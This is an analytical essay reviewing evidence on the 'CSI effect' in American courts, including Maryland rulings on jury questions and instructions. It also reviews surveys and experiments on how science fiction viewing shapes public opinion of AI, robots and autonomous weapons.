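If CSI made real jurors acquit people they would otherwise have convicted, acquittals should have risen after the programme began in October 2000. Cole and Dioso-Villa tested this with court records in *Investigating the 'CSI Effect' Effect* (2009). They approached all fifty American states, but only eight had suitable figures from both before and after 2000: California, Florida, Hawaii, Illinois, New York, North Carolina, Texas and Vermont. With the federal courts, they had 132 annual acquittal rates between 1986 and 2008, almost all for felonies (serious crimes).

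Acquittals rose slightly in 2001 and 2002, then fell back to the level of 1998 to 2000. The rise had begun before CSI started, and the combined rate in 1996 was as high as in the two years after the programme's start. In the federal courts, acquittals fell to 11% in 2005 and stayed at about that historically low level.

The researchers first treated each state's acquittal rate in each year as one observation and found no statistically significant change, whether they divided the years at 2000, 2001, 2002 or 2003. Because that method gives Vermont's handful of trials as much weight as California's thousands, they repeated the analysis with each trial as one observation. This time, acquittals were significantly more common after 2001 and after 2002 than before CSI, but not after 2003. However, acquittals had also risen significantly between 1997–1999 and 2000, when the programme had barely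 begun, and the increase disappeared when the researchers compared the later years with 2000 alone.

Other counts of acquittals support the same conclusion. Loeffler found no increase in four large states, all of which are also in Cole and Dioso-Villa's data. In Canada, Dupont found that acquittals rose after 2000 but had already been rising for a long time.

These records are good evidence against the most alarming claims, such as a prosecutor's statement that television made the job "nearly impossible". Where a trial took place mattered much more than whether it came before or after CSI. But a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. If one trial in ten rested on circumstantial evidence alone, and CSI raised the acquittal rate in those trials from 30% to 40%, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point. An effect limited to such trials is a serious possibility, since the reanalysis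 of the Michigan answers found an indirect link between viewing and verdicts only in circumstantial cases. The court records don't distinguish cases by type of evidence, or even by type of crime.

Acquittals could also stay steady if some jurors demanded too much forensic evidence and others trusted it too much. Prosecutors might have kept acquittals steady as jurors became harder to convince, by dropping weak cases, removing CSI fans from juries or explaining missing evidence better. Cole and Dioso-Villa raise these possibilities themselves. The records also cover only trials that ended in a conviction or an acquittal, so they leave out hung juries, the most likely result if CSI fans were a stubborn minority on their juries.

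### Questions to prospective jurors

Judges had to respond to the CSI effect before researchers knew whether it existed. A Delaware judge wrote in 2007 that there was "enough of a possibility of it that it cannot be ignored", though he did not find that the effect existed. Lawyers began to ask potential jurors about television during voir dire. Prosecutors with little forensic evidence might want to remove heavy viewers, and defence lawyers might want to remove them when the prosecution relies on laboratory evidence. The mock trials offer little evidence that this would help either side.

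Most courts have allowed such questions. In a Mississippi case, a prosecutor told prospective jurors that CSI was make-believe and asked them to promise not to "speculate" because there was no DNA or fingerprint evidence. In 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that this was not an improper attempt to commit them to a verdict. Courts have also accepted CSI viewing as a legitimate reason for removing a juror when the other side argued that the real reason was race. Since viewing predicts verdicts poorly, lawyers could use it as a pretext for removing jurors because of race.

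Cole and Dioso-Villa advise judges to stop lawyers from telling prospective jurors what forensic science can "really" do. A judge can't easily check such statements, and they may create a bias instead of uncovering one. A prosecutor who tries to correct television by playing down what laboratories can do might leave jurors underestimating them.

Maryland has been stricter than Mississippi. Before Jamal Charles and Dwayne Drake stood trial over a man's death, the prosecution proposed three questions about "CSI type" evidence. According to the law firm Silverman Thompson's *Drake v. State* (2010), the judge instead wrote a single question, assuming that the jurors watched programmes such as CSI and *Law & Order* and asking whether they would be unable to "convict" without scientific evidence of that kind. The jury found both men guilty of second-degree murder.

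An appeals court approved the question as a way to find people who would never convict without such evidence. The Maryland Court of Appeals, then the state's highest court, disagreed. In *Jamal Charles and Dwayne Drake v. State of Maryland*, Judge Battaglia (2010) explained that the wording was not neutral because it suggested that the jury could only convict. This objection applies whether or not the CSI effect is real, because a judge can look for jurors who demand too much evidence without hinting at the verdict.

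The change came too late for some defendants. At Armstead's trial in March 2009, the judge asked a CSI question and the defence lawyer did not object. In 2018 the Maryland courts ruled that the lawyer's failure to object was not incompetent representation, because the lawyer could not have been expected to foresee the 2010 decision.

### Instructions to the jury

Some judges also tell jurors that the prosecution need not produce forensic evidence. Ohio's standard jury instructions mention CSI by name. In Baltimore, Judge Wanda Heard, whom Cole and Dioso-Villa describe as a believer in the CSI effect, wrote her own instruction on scientific evidence. An instruction could save prosecutors the time they spend calling witnesses to explain why there were no fingerprints. But jurors already hear an instruction on reasonable doubt, and a judge who stresses what prosecutors don't have to produce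 may seem to favour them. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried concluded that the evidence was too thin to justify a standard instruction, though he allowed that further research might support one for rape cases without DNA evidence.

The disputed Maryland jury instruction, as Battaglia (2014) set it out in *Robinson v. State*, allowed jurors to consider the absence of particular tests and told them to weigh "all of the evidence or lack of evidence". It also stated that there was "no legal requirement that the State utilize any specific investigative technique or scientific test". A lower appeal court had looked favourably on such an instruction in 2007, and the Maryland Court of Appeals considered it in four cases between 2011 and 2014.

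In the first of those cases, *Amardo Annier Atkins v. State of Maryland*, Judge Greene accepted that the statement was arguably legally correct, but found that in the context of that trial it was a comment on the evidence and violated the defendant's right to a fair trial. Later that year, Judge Harrell (2011) considered a case where the trial judge had given the same instruction before closing arguments. The timing matters because no defence lawyer had yet told the jury in closing that the law demands forensic tests.

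Maryland's highest court tightened the rule in *Emmanuel Ford Robinson v. State of Maryland* (2014). A judge could give the instruction only to correct a serious misstatement of the law, and only with "legal and empirical proof" that a CSI effect exists. Given the research described here, a prosecutor would struggle to provide that proof. Delaware's judge had acted on just the possibility of such an effect.

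In 2021 the court ordered a new trial in *Taylor v. State*. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict on the word of a single eyewitness, then listed kinds of evidence the prosecution did not have to produce. *Criminal Legal News* reports that the judge never told them to consider the lack of evidence or reminded them of the prosecution's burden of proof. Under the resulting rule, as summarised by the Maryland State Bar Association, a judge may give the instruction only after the defence has strongly suggested that the prosecution must present forensic evidence, and must then restate that the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

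The court treated the jury's initial even split in Taylor's case as further evidence that the faulty instruction had affected the verdict. This is reasonable, since a small influence is most likely to change the verdict when a jury is closely divided. But the split shows only that the jury could have reached either verdict, and nobody knows what it would have decided without the instruction.

In a conference poster, *Mock Jurors' Need for Forensic Evidence*, Klentz, Hale and colleagues (2021) reported on 863 online mock jurors. Jurors who felt a strong need for forensic evidence rated the defendant as less guilty, but this need was unrelated to how much crime drama they watched. Instructions meant to remedy the problem had no effect. If that holds in real trials, such instructions do not help prosecutors as they hope, and Maryland's judges may have overestimated the harm to defendants. However,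 the published abstract is only three sentences long, and jurors may take more notice of a judge in a courtroom than of a paragraph on a screen.

Testimony about missing evidence may have more influence. Cole and Dioso-Villa describe an experiment by Jenkins and Schuller (2007) on a simulated sexual assault case involving a "date-rape" drug. Tests had found no trace of the drug, which should have helped the defendant, but an explanation of why tests might miss it "completely negated" that advantage. Such an explanation can correct a juror who thinks that laboratories detect everything, but it can also lead jurors to ignore a negative test that they should give some weight.

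## Science fiction viewing and opinions of AI: the survey evidence

Most researchers who study science fiction and opinions of AI compare the survey answers of viewers and non-viewers, as the Michigan researchers did with crime drama. On the whole, the surveys don't find that science fiction fans are hostile to AI. Many of the researchers start from cultivation theory, which might predict hostility because so many films feature murderous machines.

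### How cultivation research works

A cultivation study has two stages. In the first, called content analysis, coders watch a sample of programmes and count how often something appears, such as a violent crime or a police officer. Where the counts differ from reality, they give researchers a "television answer" to certain factual questions. In the second stage, researchers put those questions to the public and compare heavy viewers with light viewers of similar age, sex, education and so on. Gerbner called the gap between the two groups the cultivation differential, which he defined as "the difference in the percent giving the 'television answer'" (quoted on A First Look, the website of a communication theory textbook).

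In a well-known example from the 1970s, Gerbner and Larry Gross asked what share of people work in law enforcement, a job that television drama greatly overrepresents. A First Look summarises the result as if heavy viewers believed 5% and light viewers believed 1%. This exaggerates the gap, because respondents had to choose between those two figures. Heavy viewers chose 5% more often than light viewers did, but many people in both groups chose each figure. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives, a pattern Gerbner named the "mean world syndrome".

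In 1980 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed survey data that Gerbner's team had used. When he controlled for several background characteristics at once, most of the link between television viewing and beliefs disappeared. He also found that people who never watched television gave more fearful answers than light viewers, which is hard to explain if television causes the fear.

Gerbner's team replied that television need not move everyone in the same direction. Heavy viewing might draw groups with different views toward a shared middle, and a rise in one group and a fall in another would then cancel out in the overall figures. They called this mainstreaming, and Daniel Romer, in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Cumulative Exposure*, still considers it one of the theory's most important features. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Unless researchers specify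 in advance which groups should converge, an overall link of zero could mean either that television has no effect or that it has two opposite effects.

The theory's focus on television as a whole made sense when three American networks drew more than 90% of the evening audience. As viewers gained more choice, researchers began to study genres separately, and the surveys on science fiction and AI belong to this later work. But studying genres makes confounding harder to avoid. How much television people watch depends heavily on their free time, whereas people often choose science fiction because they already like technology.

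Research on AI also largely skips the first stage. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that earlier accounts of AI in science fiction were not systematic analyses. Those accounts suggest that menacing machines such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* overshadow helpful ones such as Data in *Star Trek*. Without a proper count, there is no agreed "television answer" about AI, and researchers could interpret a link in either direction between viewing and opinions of AI as cultivation.

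### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis of cultivation research since the 1970s pooled 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples. The average correlation was 0.107, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. It varied little between kinds of study.

Suppose that half of the population are heavy viewers and that half hold a particular belief. If the correlation between these two yes-or-no measures is r, the share of heavy viewers who hold the belief is

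½ + r/2.

With r = 0.107, about 55% of heavy viewers would hold the belief, compared with 45% of light viewers.

The gap is smaller if viewing and belief are both matters of degree. If both follow bell curves and a researcher splits each at its median, the share of heavy viewers in the upper half for belief is

½ + arcsin(r)/π,

which gives 53% against 47%. Either way, replacing twelve light viewers with twelve heavy ones would add roughly one believer to the group.

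Even this small figure may overstate television's effect, because it includes any confounding the original studies failed to remove. Smaller samples also produced larger effects, which often happens when small studies that find nothing go unpublished. But people remember their viewing poorly, and such errors tend to make correlations look weaker than they are.

In the meta-analysis, total viewing also had a stronger effect than viewing of particular genres, which is some evidence against the idea that science fiction matters more than television in general. For social media, by contrast, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, found larger effects for exposure to specific kinds of content than for general use. The average across the 460 effect sizes they pooled was 0.123.

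### Support for AI among viewers

The claim that science fiction fans favour AI comes largely from an online survey of about 1,900 American adults in March 2020. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch science fiction. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society.

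Most of this difference seems to disappear in a fuller analysis of the same survey. Brewer and colleagues combined three questions, on developing AI, funding research and banning AI, into an index of support that runs from 0 to 4. They controlled for age, sex, education, income, religious attendance, party, deference to scientists, how often people followed technology news, and several other characteristics. Each step up a four-point scale of science fiction viewing was then associated with 0.04 points more support, which was not statistically significant and would amount to only 0.12 points between the least and most frequent viewers.

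Controlling for how closely people follow technology news may hide part of science fiction's effect. This would happen if science fiction leads people to follow the news and the news makes them warmer toward AI. If people instead follow the news and watch science fiction because they already like technology, the control is appropriate. The first survey can't show which is true.

The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again six months later to look for changes in opinion. Science fiction viewing did not predict any change (0.02 points per step), whereas following technology news predicted a modest rise in support (0.10 points per step). This is better evidence than a single survey because it accounts for people's initial opinions. But for someone who has watched robot films since childhood, most of any effect would have happened before the first interview.

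Brewer and colleagues did find that viewing was related to scores on the index when combined with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, frequent science fiction viewers scored higher at the second interview than non-viewers (2.89 versus 2.30). Among people who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or co-workers, frequent viewers scored lower (1.77 versus 2.48). The researchers suggest that upbeat news helps fans dismiss the frightening films, whereas fans who talk about technology with others dwell on them.

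The published coefficients imply gaps that large only for unusual people, those who follow technology news nearly every day but hardly ever talk about it, or the reverse. Among people who do both nearly every day, the coefficients imply that the most frequent viewers would score about 0.2 points lower than non-viewers. All the combinations together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in opinion. The researchers had predicted the result for news, but not the direction of the result for conversation.

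The interviewers also asked people what first came to mind when they heard "artificial intelligence". General answers such as "robots" or "computers" came from 48%, and 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 of the 1,936 respondents named *The Terminator* or Skynet, the film's hostile computer system. Frequent viewers were more likely than others to mention fiction, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. People who mentioned fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else.

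A more recent survey found one negative link. *The Future of Farming* (Bingaman and Tellesen, 2025) reports a February and March 2025 survey of 601 Californians about AI in agriculture. People who watched more science fiction expected AI to do less good and more harm to farming, by 0.11 points per step of viewing on a four-point scale. The researchers suggest that viewers associate AI with post-apocalyptic films, in which food is often scarce.

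The result could easily be due to chance. Bingaman and Tellesen tested eleven opinions, and viewing was linked to only this one. If science fiction affected none of them and the tests were independent, about one such survey in ten would still produce at least one link significant at the 1% level, as this one was. Viewers were also no less willing than other people to support using AI to manage crops, animals, water or supply chains, which would be surprising if they expected it to ruin farming. Nor did they expect AI to do more harm to society as a whole than non-viewers did.

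Surveys on other technologies disagree in a similar way. One found that science fiction viewers were more supportive of gene editing, and another found no link. In his review, Pintér concludes that science fiction's effect on the public is complex and depends strongly on context. The survey results fit that conclusion, but they also fit an average effect close to zero, with chance producing a positive link in one survey and a negative one in the next.

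### What viewers think AI can do

Surveys of support for AI measure attitudes, but *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring beliefs about AI's capabilities. In spring 2020, the researchers asked 1,222 Americans which of ten things AI can do. About half (624) chose replacing human jobs, 532 chose surveillance, 228 chose taking over the world and 87 chose feeling emotion.

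People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs and run surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news. Many respondents used both sources, and the researchers did not control for age, education or anything else. Still, if films strongly influenced beliefs about an AI takeover, this comparison should have shown some sign of it.

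Nader and colleagues found larger differences between people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically and people who thought it does not. The table compares these two groups and omits people with no opinion on realism.

| Belief | Portrayals realistic | Portrayals unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
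| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

(The first and last rows also leave out people who gave a neutral answer to that question.)

The article describes the first group as nearly four times more likely to imagine a relationship with an AI, but that figure is a ratio of odds. In percentages, the group was a little under three times as likely. For belief in a robot takeover, the article reports a p-value of 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 surveys. The printed counts instead imply a p-value of about 0.19, or roughly one in five. The survey therefore doesn't establish a link between that belief and finding films realistic.

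The rows on jobs and surveillance suggest that people who found the films realistic tended to underestimate AI. Governments and companies were already using AI for surveillance in 2020, yet these people were more likely than others to deny that it could do this. Nader and colleagues suspect that films concentrate on love stories and killer robots while the news covers jobs and privacy. A viewer who relied on films could then exaggerate some risks and overlook others.

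But people must use what they already believe about AI to judge whether a film is realistic. Someone who thinks they could grow fond of a machine will probably find *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, more believable, so the belief would explain the opinion of the film. The first row is also a poor test of accuracy, since respondents were predicting their own feelings and may have known them well.

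### Belief that a technology will arrive

In February 2024, communication researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist: uploading a human mind to a computer, and terraforming, or transforming another planet so that humans can live there. They asked respondents how much they supported developing each technology and how likely they thought humans were to develop it. The second question makes the survey unusually relevant because it measures beliefs about what technology will be able to do.

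Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction, from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). Those who watched at least a few times a month also said how mentally and how emotionally immersed they felt. The researchers averaged these two answers into a score for absorption, or narrative transportation, from 0 to 3. They also scored belief that each technology was likely from 0 to 3. They controlled for total viewing, politics, religion, sex, age, race, education, income and how closely people followed science and technology news.

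They analysed the answers with a mediation model, which divides the link between two things into a direct part and a part that passes through a third thing. It consists of two equations:

absorption = a × viewing + controls

belief = c′ × viewing + b × absorption + controls

The direct link between viewing and belief is *c′*. Each additional step of viewing goes with an increase of *a* points in absorption, and each additional point of absorption goes with an increase of *b* points in belief, so the indirect link is *a* × *b*. The total link is *c′* + *a* × *b*.

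| | Mind uploading is likely | Terraforming is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link with viewing (c′) | not significant | not significant |
| Link with absorption (b) | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Indirect link through absorption (a × b) | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Total link with viewing | not significant | 0.08 |
| Link with following science and technology news | 0.29 | 0.29 |

For terraforming, the figures imply that each step up in viewing frequency went with about 0.7 points more absorption, and therefore with 0.11 points more belief. The total link between viewing and belief was slightly lower because the direct link was slightly negative. A person with the highest absorption score would rate terraforming about half a point more likely than a similar person with the lowest score who watched equally often. For mind uploading, the evidence for an indirect link was weak because the 95% confidence interval,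 0.001 to 0.13, only just excluded zero.

The researchers argue that absorption may be the mechanism through which science fiction makes these technologies seem likely. The survey is consistent with this, but the model can't confirm it because the researchers had to assume the order of events. One could reorder the variables and calculate an indirect effect from the same answers. For example, a viewer who already expects humans to settle Mars may, for that reason, be more absorbed by *The Expanse*, a series featuring a centuries-long project to terraform the planet.

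The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their survey whether the viewing or the opinions came first, though they doubt that many people feel strongly enough about terraforming to choose programmes because of it. But even without strong views on terraforming, people who are enthusiastic about technology in general might watch more science fiction, enjoy it more and expect more from engineers. The researchers controlled for interest in science news, which probably captures only part of that enthusiasm.

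Another problem is that everyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month received an absorption score of zero, even someone who saw one film every two months and found it completely absorbing. The scoring therefore creates part of the link between viewing and absorption. The coefficient for absorption also partly compares regular viewers with everyone else, not just absorbed viewers with bored ones.

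Randomly assigning people to watch a film could show whether watching it causes absorption, but not whether absorption changes beliefs. Viewers who became absorbed could still differ in other ways from those who didn't, so researchers would also need to change absorption itself, as Green and Brock tried to do with their reading instructions. Repeated surveys of the same people would provide weaker evidence, but could at least show whether absorption came before the belief.

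Even if absorption strengthened these beliefs, the survey couldn't show that it made them less accurate. The researchers gave no date, so "very likely" could mean within 20 years or within a thousand, and no present-day fact can prove either answer wrong. The average respondent leaned slightly toward thinking that both technologies would arrive. If that is too optimistic, the news deserves at least as much suspicion as fiction, since following the news was much more strongly linked to both beliefs. In 2022, for example, a New York Times headline reported a NASA scientist's view that "we can terraform Mars and maybe Venus, too".

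### Imagined futures and expected ones

Unlike most questionnaires, interviews can show how people use fiction when they reason about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and another 30 in 2024–25. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The researchers asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

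Science fiction strongly influenced what the students could imagine. Fifty of the 60 mentioned it without prompting, often naming *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when they described a bad future. Some gave only the title and assumed the interviewer would understand. Most students found good futures harder to describe, and their descriptions seldom went far beyond smart homes and robots that did the housework. But being asked to describe a "very negative future" easily brings films to mind, so the number of references may overstate how often students think of fiction when they consider AI in daily life.

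Fiction had less influence on what the students expected. Most thought the films exaggerated real problems, and many placed the worst scenarios 100 or 200 years away. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. A few said the films' relentless gloom had made them more positive about AI. This suggests that people can know a story well, and even find it hard to stop thinking about, without believing it.

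Vicsek and Pinter also see a risk of the opposite error, that people may dismiss a genuine concern about AI because it sounds like a film plot. Fiction would then lead them to underestimate AI, and a survey that measured only fear would miss this effect. The interviews suggest this possibility but don't show how common it is.

Some students had absorbed the stories without seeing the films. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Others knew about robot uprisings from friends or internet jokes. As with the CSI effect, comparing viewers with non-viewers would miss this second-hand influence, so the lack of a clear link between viewing and support for AI doesn't prove that science fiction hasn't affected public opinion.

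OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds of interviews, and the students in the second round drew more on their own experience. In 2021–22, many had used nothing more advanced than a digital assistant such as Siri, and they often assumed that AI would not produce genuine art for the foreseeable future, if ever. By 2024–25, that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over creative work. The two rounds involved different students, so the interviews don't show individuals changing their minds. But the earlier group had underestimated AI despite knowing many stories about brilliant machines. Vicsek and Pinter attribute the later group's different expectations mainly to having used the technology.

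## Robot films and the phrase "killer robots": the experiments

Experiments on robots and AI can avoid the confounding found in the surveys, because the researcher decides who sees the film. But these experiments have mostly measured how people felt about the technology, and seldom what people thought it could do.

### Learning facts from stories

Readers pick up both true and false information from fiction. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes several experiments, including one by Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in which people read stories containing correct and incorrect information. When they took a quiz about the real world soon afterwards, they used both kinds in their answers. To take an invented example, someone who had read about a character's trip to "Sydney, the capital of Australia" might give Sydney as the capital.

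Most of these experiments used stories with familiar settings. Rapp and colleagues (2014) varied the setting and found that readers also used information from fantastic stories to answer real-world questions, but less than information from everyday stories. Readers may find it easier to separate what they learn about an invented world from what they know about their own.

If that holds for films, a crime drama set in present-day Las Vegas should mislead people more than a space adventure, and a film about a household robot in the near future should fall in between. But the comparison with AI is loose. The intelligent machine in a science fiction film is usually the fantastic element itself, which gives viewers a reason to discount it. On the other hand, most viewers know much less about AI than about capital cities, so they are less able to correct a mistake. The quizzes also came soon after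 the reading, so they don't show how long such mistakes last.

### *Robot and Frank*

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch all of *Robot and Frank* (2012), about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Both are science fiction films of nearly the same length, and the students found them equally absorbing. After excluding people who missed the follow-up or already knew one of the films, the researchers were left with 56 participants, 41 of them women, with an average age of 21.

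The students answered three sets of questions on five-point scales, right after the film and again about two weeks later. The first set asked how clear an idea they had of what humanlike robots could do for elderly people. The second asked how well such robots fitted their principles and self-image, and the third asked whether they would use one for themselves or a relative. The researchers expected the film to make the idea clearer, which would make robots seem a better fit and so make people more willing to use them.

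| | After the film | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the film on clarity | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Link between clarity and fit with the self | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Link between fit with the self and willingness to use a robot | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Indirect effect on willingness along this route | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Direct effect on willingness | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Total effect on willingness | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |

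The indirect effect, again the product of its links (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30), was statistically significant both times. It was in the direction of more acceptance of robots, the opposite of what people usually fear from science fiction.

The total effect matters more because it compares the two groups as they actually were, and it was small and far from significant. The direct effect and the indirect route add up to 0.33, but the total was only 0.16, so the remaining routes must have lowered willingness by about 0.17 points. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can also put people off, so some students may have understood care robots better and liked them less.

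These results are uncertain because the study had so few students. The margin of error on the first total effect runs from about a third of a point less willing to two-thirds of a point more willing. With groups of 27 and 29, the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.75 standard deviations or larger, more than twice the average effect of stories on beliefs that Rahmani and colleagues found. The researchers acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect a total effect. The indirect effect could also be confounded, because only the film was randomly assigned. Students who like gadgets, for example, might both have clearer ideas about robots and feel more comfortable with them.

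The film's effect on clarity is much firmer, since it was large and hardly faded in two weeks. Clarity is also the closest this experiment comes to measuring a belief about capability. But the students were rating their own understanding, with statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". After watching a robot look after an old man for an hour and a half, they could name chores from the film. The researchers didn't ask whether real robots could do those chores, so a viewer could have left with a very clear but mistaken idea of what robots can do.

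The robot in *Robot and Frank* is a companion, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous machines might have had a less favourable effect. They also describe an earlier experiment by Mara and Appel (2015) that, like theirs, measured a feeling about a robot. People who read a short story about the robot found it less eerie than people who read a factual leaflet about it.

### A five-minute story about a climate march

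A much larger experiment on another subject suggests what a well-designed test could find. In *The narrative of policy change* (2023), Page, Ruebeck and Walsh studied political efficacy, the belief that government responds when citizens make demands. They recruited about 6,000 Americans online and randomly assigned some to watch a factual video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law that Congress passed in 2022. Half of those then watched a five-minute cartoon that the researchers wrote and had made for about $11,000. In it, a young woman whose dog has died in a heatwave helps organise a march, and a climate bill passes.

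The factual video raised political efficacy by 0.07 standard deviations, and the cartoon raised it by a further 0.5. On a bell curve, the cartoon's effect would move an average person from the 50th to about the 69th percentile. The cartoon also raised donations to climate lobbying groups by 19% and made people 54% more likely to look for information about nearby marches, though it had no detectable effect on emails to Congress.

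Participants may give the answers researchers seem to want, so Page and colleagues ran a disguised follow-up one to four days later, under another researcher's name. No participant reported noticing the connection, and the effect on beliefs was still strong.

The two videos differed in content as well as genre, so the experiment was not a fair comparison of fiction and fact. The factual video explained emissions targets and the contents of a law. In the cartoon, an old man tells the heroine that protest won women the vote, and then her own protest works. Rahmani and colleagues' comparisons suggest that a documentary making the same argument as the cartoon might have done as well. The audience was also sympathetic, since everyone in the experiment already believed that humans cause climate change and only 9% were Republicans.

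It is also unclear whether the story made anyone's beliefs more accurate. Page and colleagues cite experiments in which contact from citizens changed state legislators' votes, so some increase in perceived efficacy may have been justified, but they had no benchmark for how much. They also asked participants to estimate the chance that a climate bill would pass if 2% of Americans contacted Congress, and again if 10% did. AI researchers could similarly ask people what share of a certain kind of task a current AI system completes, then compare the answers with test results from the same month.

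The direction of a story's effect is also hard to predict. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments found no evidence that the stories made people distrust government or feel powerless, although many people expect both effects.

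### The name of a campaign

The best-known experiment on robot fiction and policy concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In April 2013 a coalition of organisations led by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a ban on these weapons before anyone deployed them. Critics accused the campaign of using Hollywood to frighten people. Some specialists also thought films had shaped the debate. In 2018 the Estonian defence think tank ICDS quoted the analyst Paul Scharre wondering whether people would fear such weapons at all without the *Terminator* films.

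Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested the accusation in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter?* reports that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, nearly 40% strongly, and 53% supported the campaign for a ban.

One manipulation varied the wording of two questions, as Carpenter explained on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. For the first question, half the sample read dry military language about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". The second question asked about the campaign, either by its own name or as a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference to the answers to either question, and any differences were within the margin of error.

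The other manipulation was the order of the questions. Respondents saw a list of popular films and television series, several of them about killer robots, and ticked those they had seen. Half did this before giving their opinion of the weapons and half afterwards. If a reminder of the Terminator (what psychologists call a prime) makes people more hostile to autonomous weapons, those who had just ticked the film should have been more opposed. Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young reported on the political science site Good Authority that the order had no significant effect on the sample as a whole.

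With 500 people in each group, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The survey is therefore good evidence that a frightening name did not create the majority against these weapons, though the name could still have changed the answers of a few per cent of people.

It's weaker evidence about films. Both versions of the question described machines that decide whom to kill, which may bring the Terminator to mind whatever the machines are called. As with *CSI*, if decades of films had already spread the fear to everyone, neither manipulation could detect it.

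Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) reports that most respondents who gave reasons for their opposition cited moral principles, such as the need for human judgment and for someone to be accountable for mistakes. Young and Carpenter add that only a few people mentioned science fiction. These reasons would make sense to someone who had never seen a robot film, though people don't always know where their opinions come from.

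The survey also measured opposition, which is an attitude, so it doesn't show whether opponents thought the weapons would work too well or not well enough. Even a question about capability would have been difficult to score because people often use the term without making clear which technologies they mean or what those technologies can do, as Bareis and Bächle point out in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*.

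### The result among science fiction fans

Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and that their opposition was stronger still if they had answered the film questions first. They call the effect strong, but it appeared only among the most devoted fans. They conclude that a person needs "deep immersion" in science fiction before its stories affect their views on foreign policy.

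This reading is plausible, since a reminder can only work on people who already have something to recall. But there are several reasons to wait for a replication before relying on it.

One problem is that the sample may have included few fans. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents were heavy viewers, with 50 in each question order, the margin of error on the effect of order among them would be about 20 percentage points, more than three times the margin for the full sample. Only a very large difference could reach statistical significance, so a statistically significant result would probably overstate the true difference.

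Researchers can also divide a sample in many ways, which raises the same problem as the eleven opinions in the California farming survey. Even if question order affected nobody, testing ten separate groups at the usual 5% significance level would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Carpenter's 2014 article described what appears to be the same survey and reported that neither film viewing nor the reminder had a significant effect on support for the weapons. That article focused on whether people had seen *The Terminator*, while the later one focused on how much science fiction they had seen. Both results can be true, but when a finding emerges only from a later analysis, readers need to know how many other analyses the researchers tried.

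The study also randomized only the order of the questions, so the link between heavy viewing and opposition could be due to confounding, as in any survey. Half the respondents reported their viewing after giving their opinion of the weapons. Someone who has just condemned killer robots may find it easier to recall films about them, so the "heavy viewers" who were asked about films first may differ slightly from those who were asked about the weapons first.

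A convincing replication would recruit several hundred fans, define "heavy viewer" in advance and ask about films in a separate, earlier survey. It could also ask what people think the weapons can do. The surveys of AI in general give little reason to expect fans to be more hostile, but weapons are a special case, and viewers who like an android such as Data may still oppose arming robots.

### How campaigners dealt with science fiction

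For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter also interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events. Her 2014 article differs from the critics' account in that science fiction seems to have held the campaign back for several years.

Scientists and philosophers worried about military robots had formed a committee by 2009 and asked established disarmament organisations for help. Carpenter writes that the organisations refused because they feared the public would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears. Newspapers had been illustrating stories about military robots with Terminators and similar machines since at least 2007. When one organisation did call for a ban, it answered the objection that autonomous military robots were "science fiction" in its statement.

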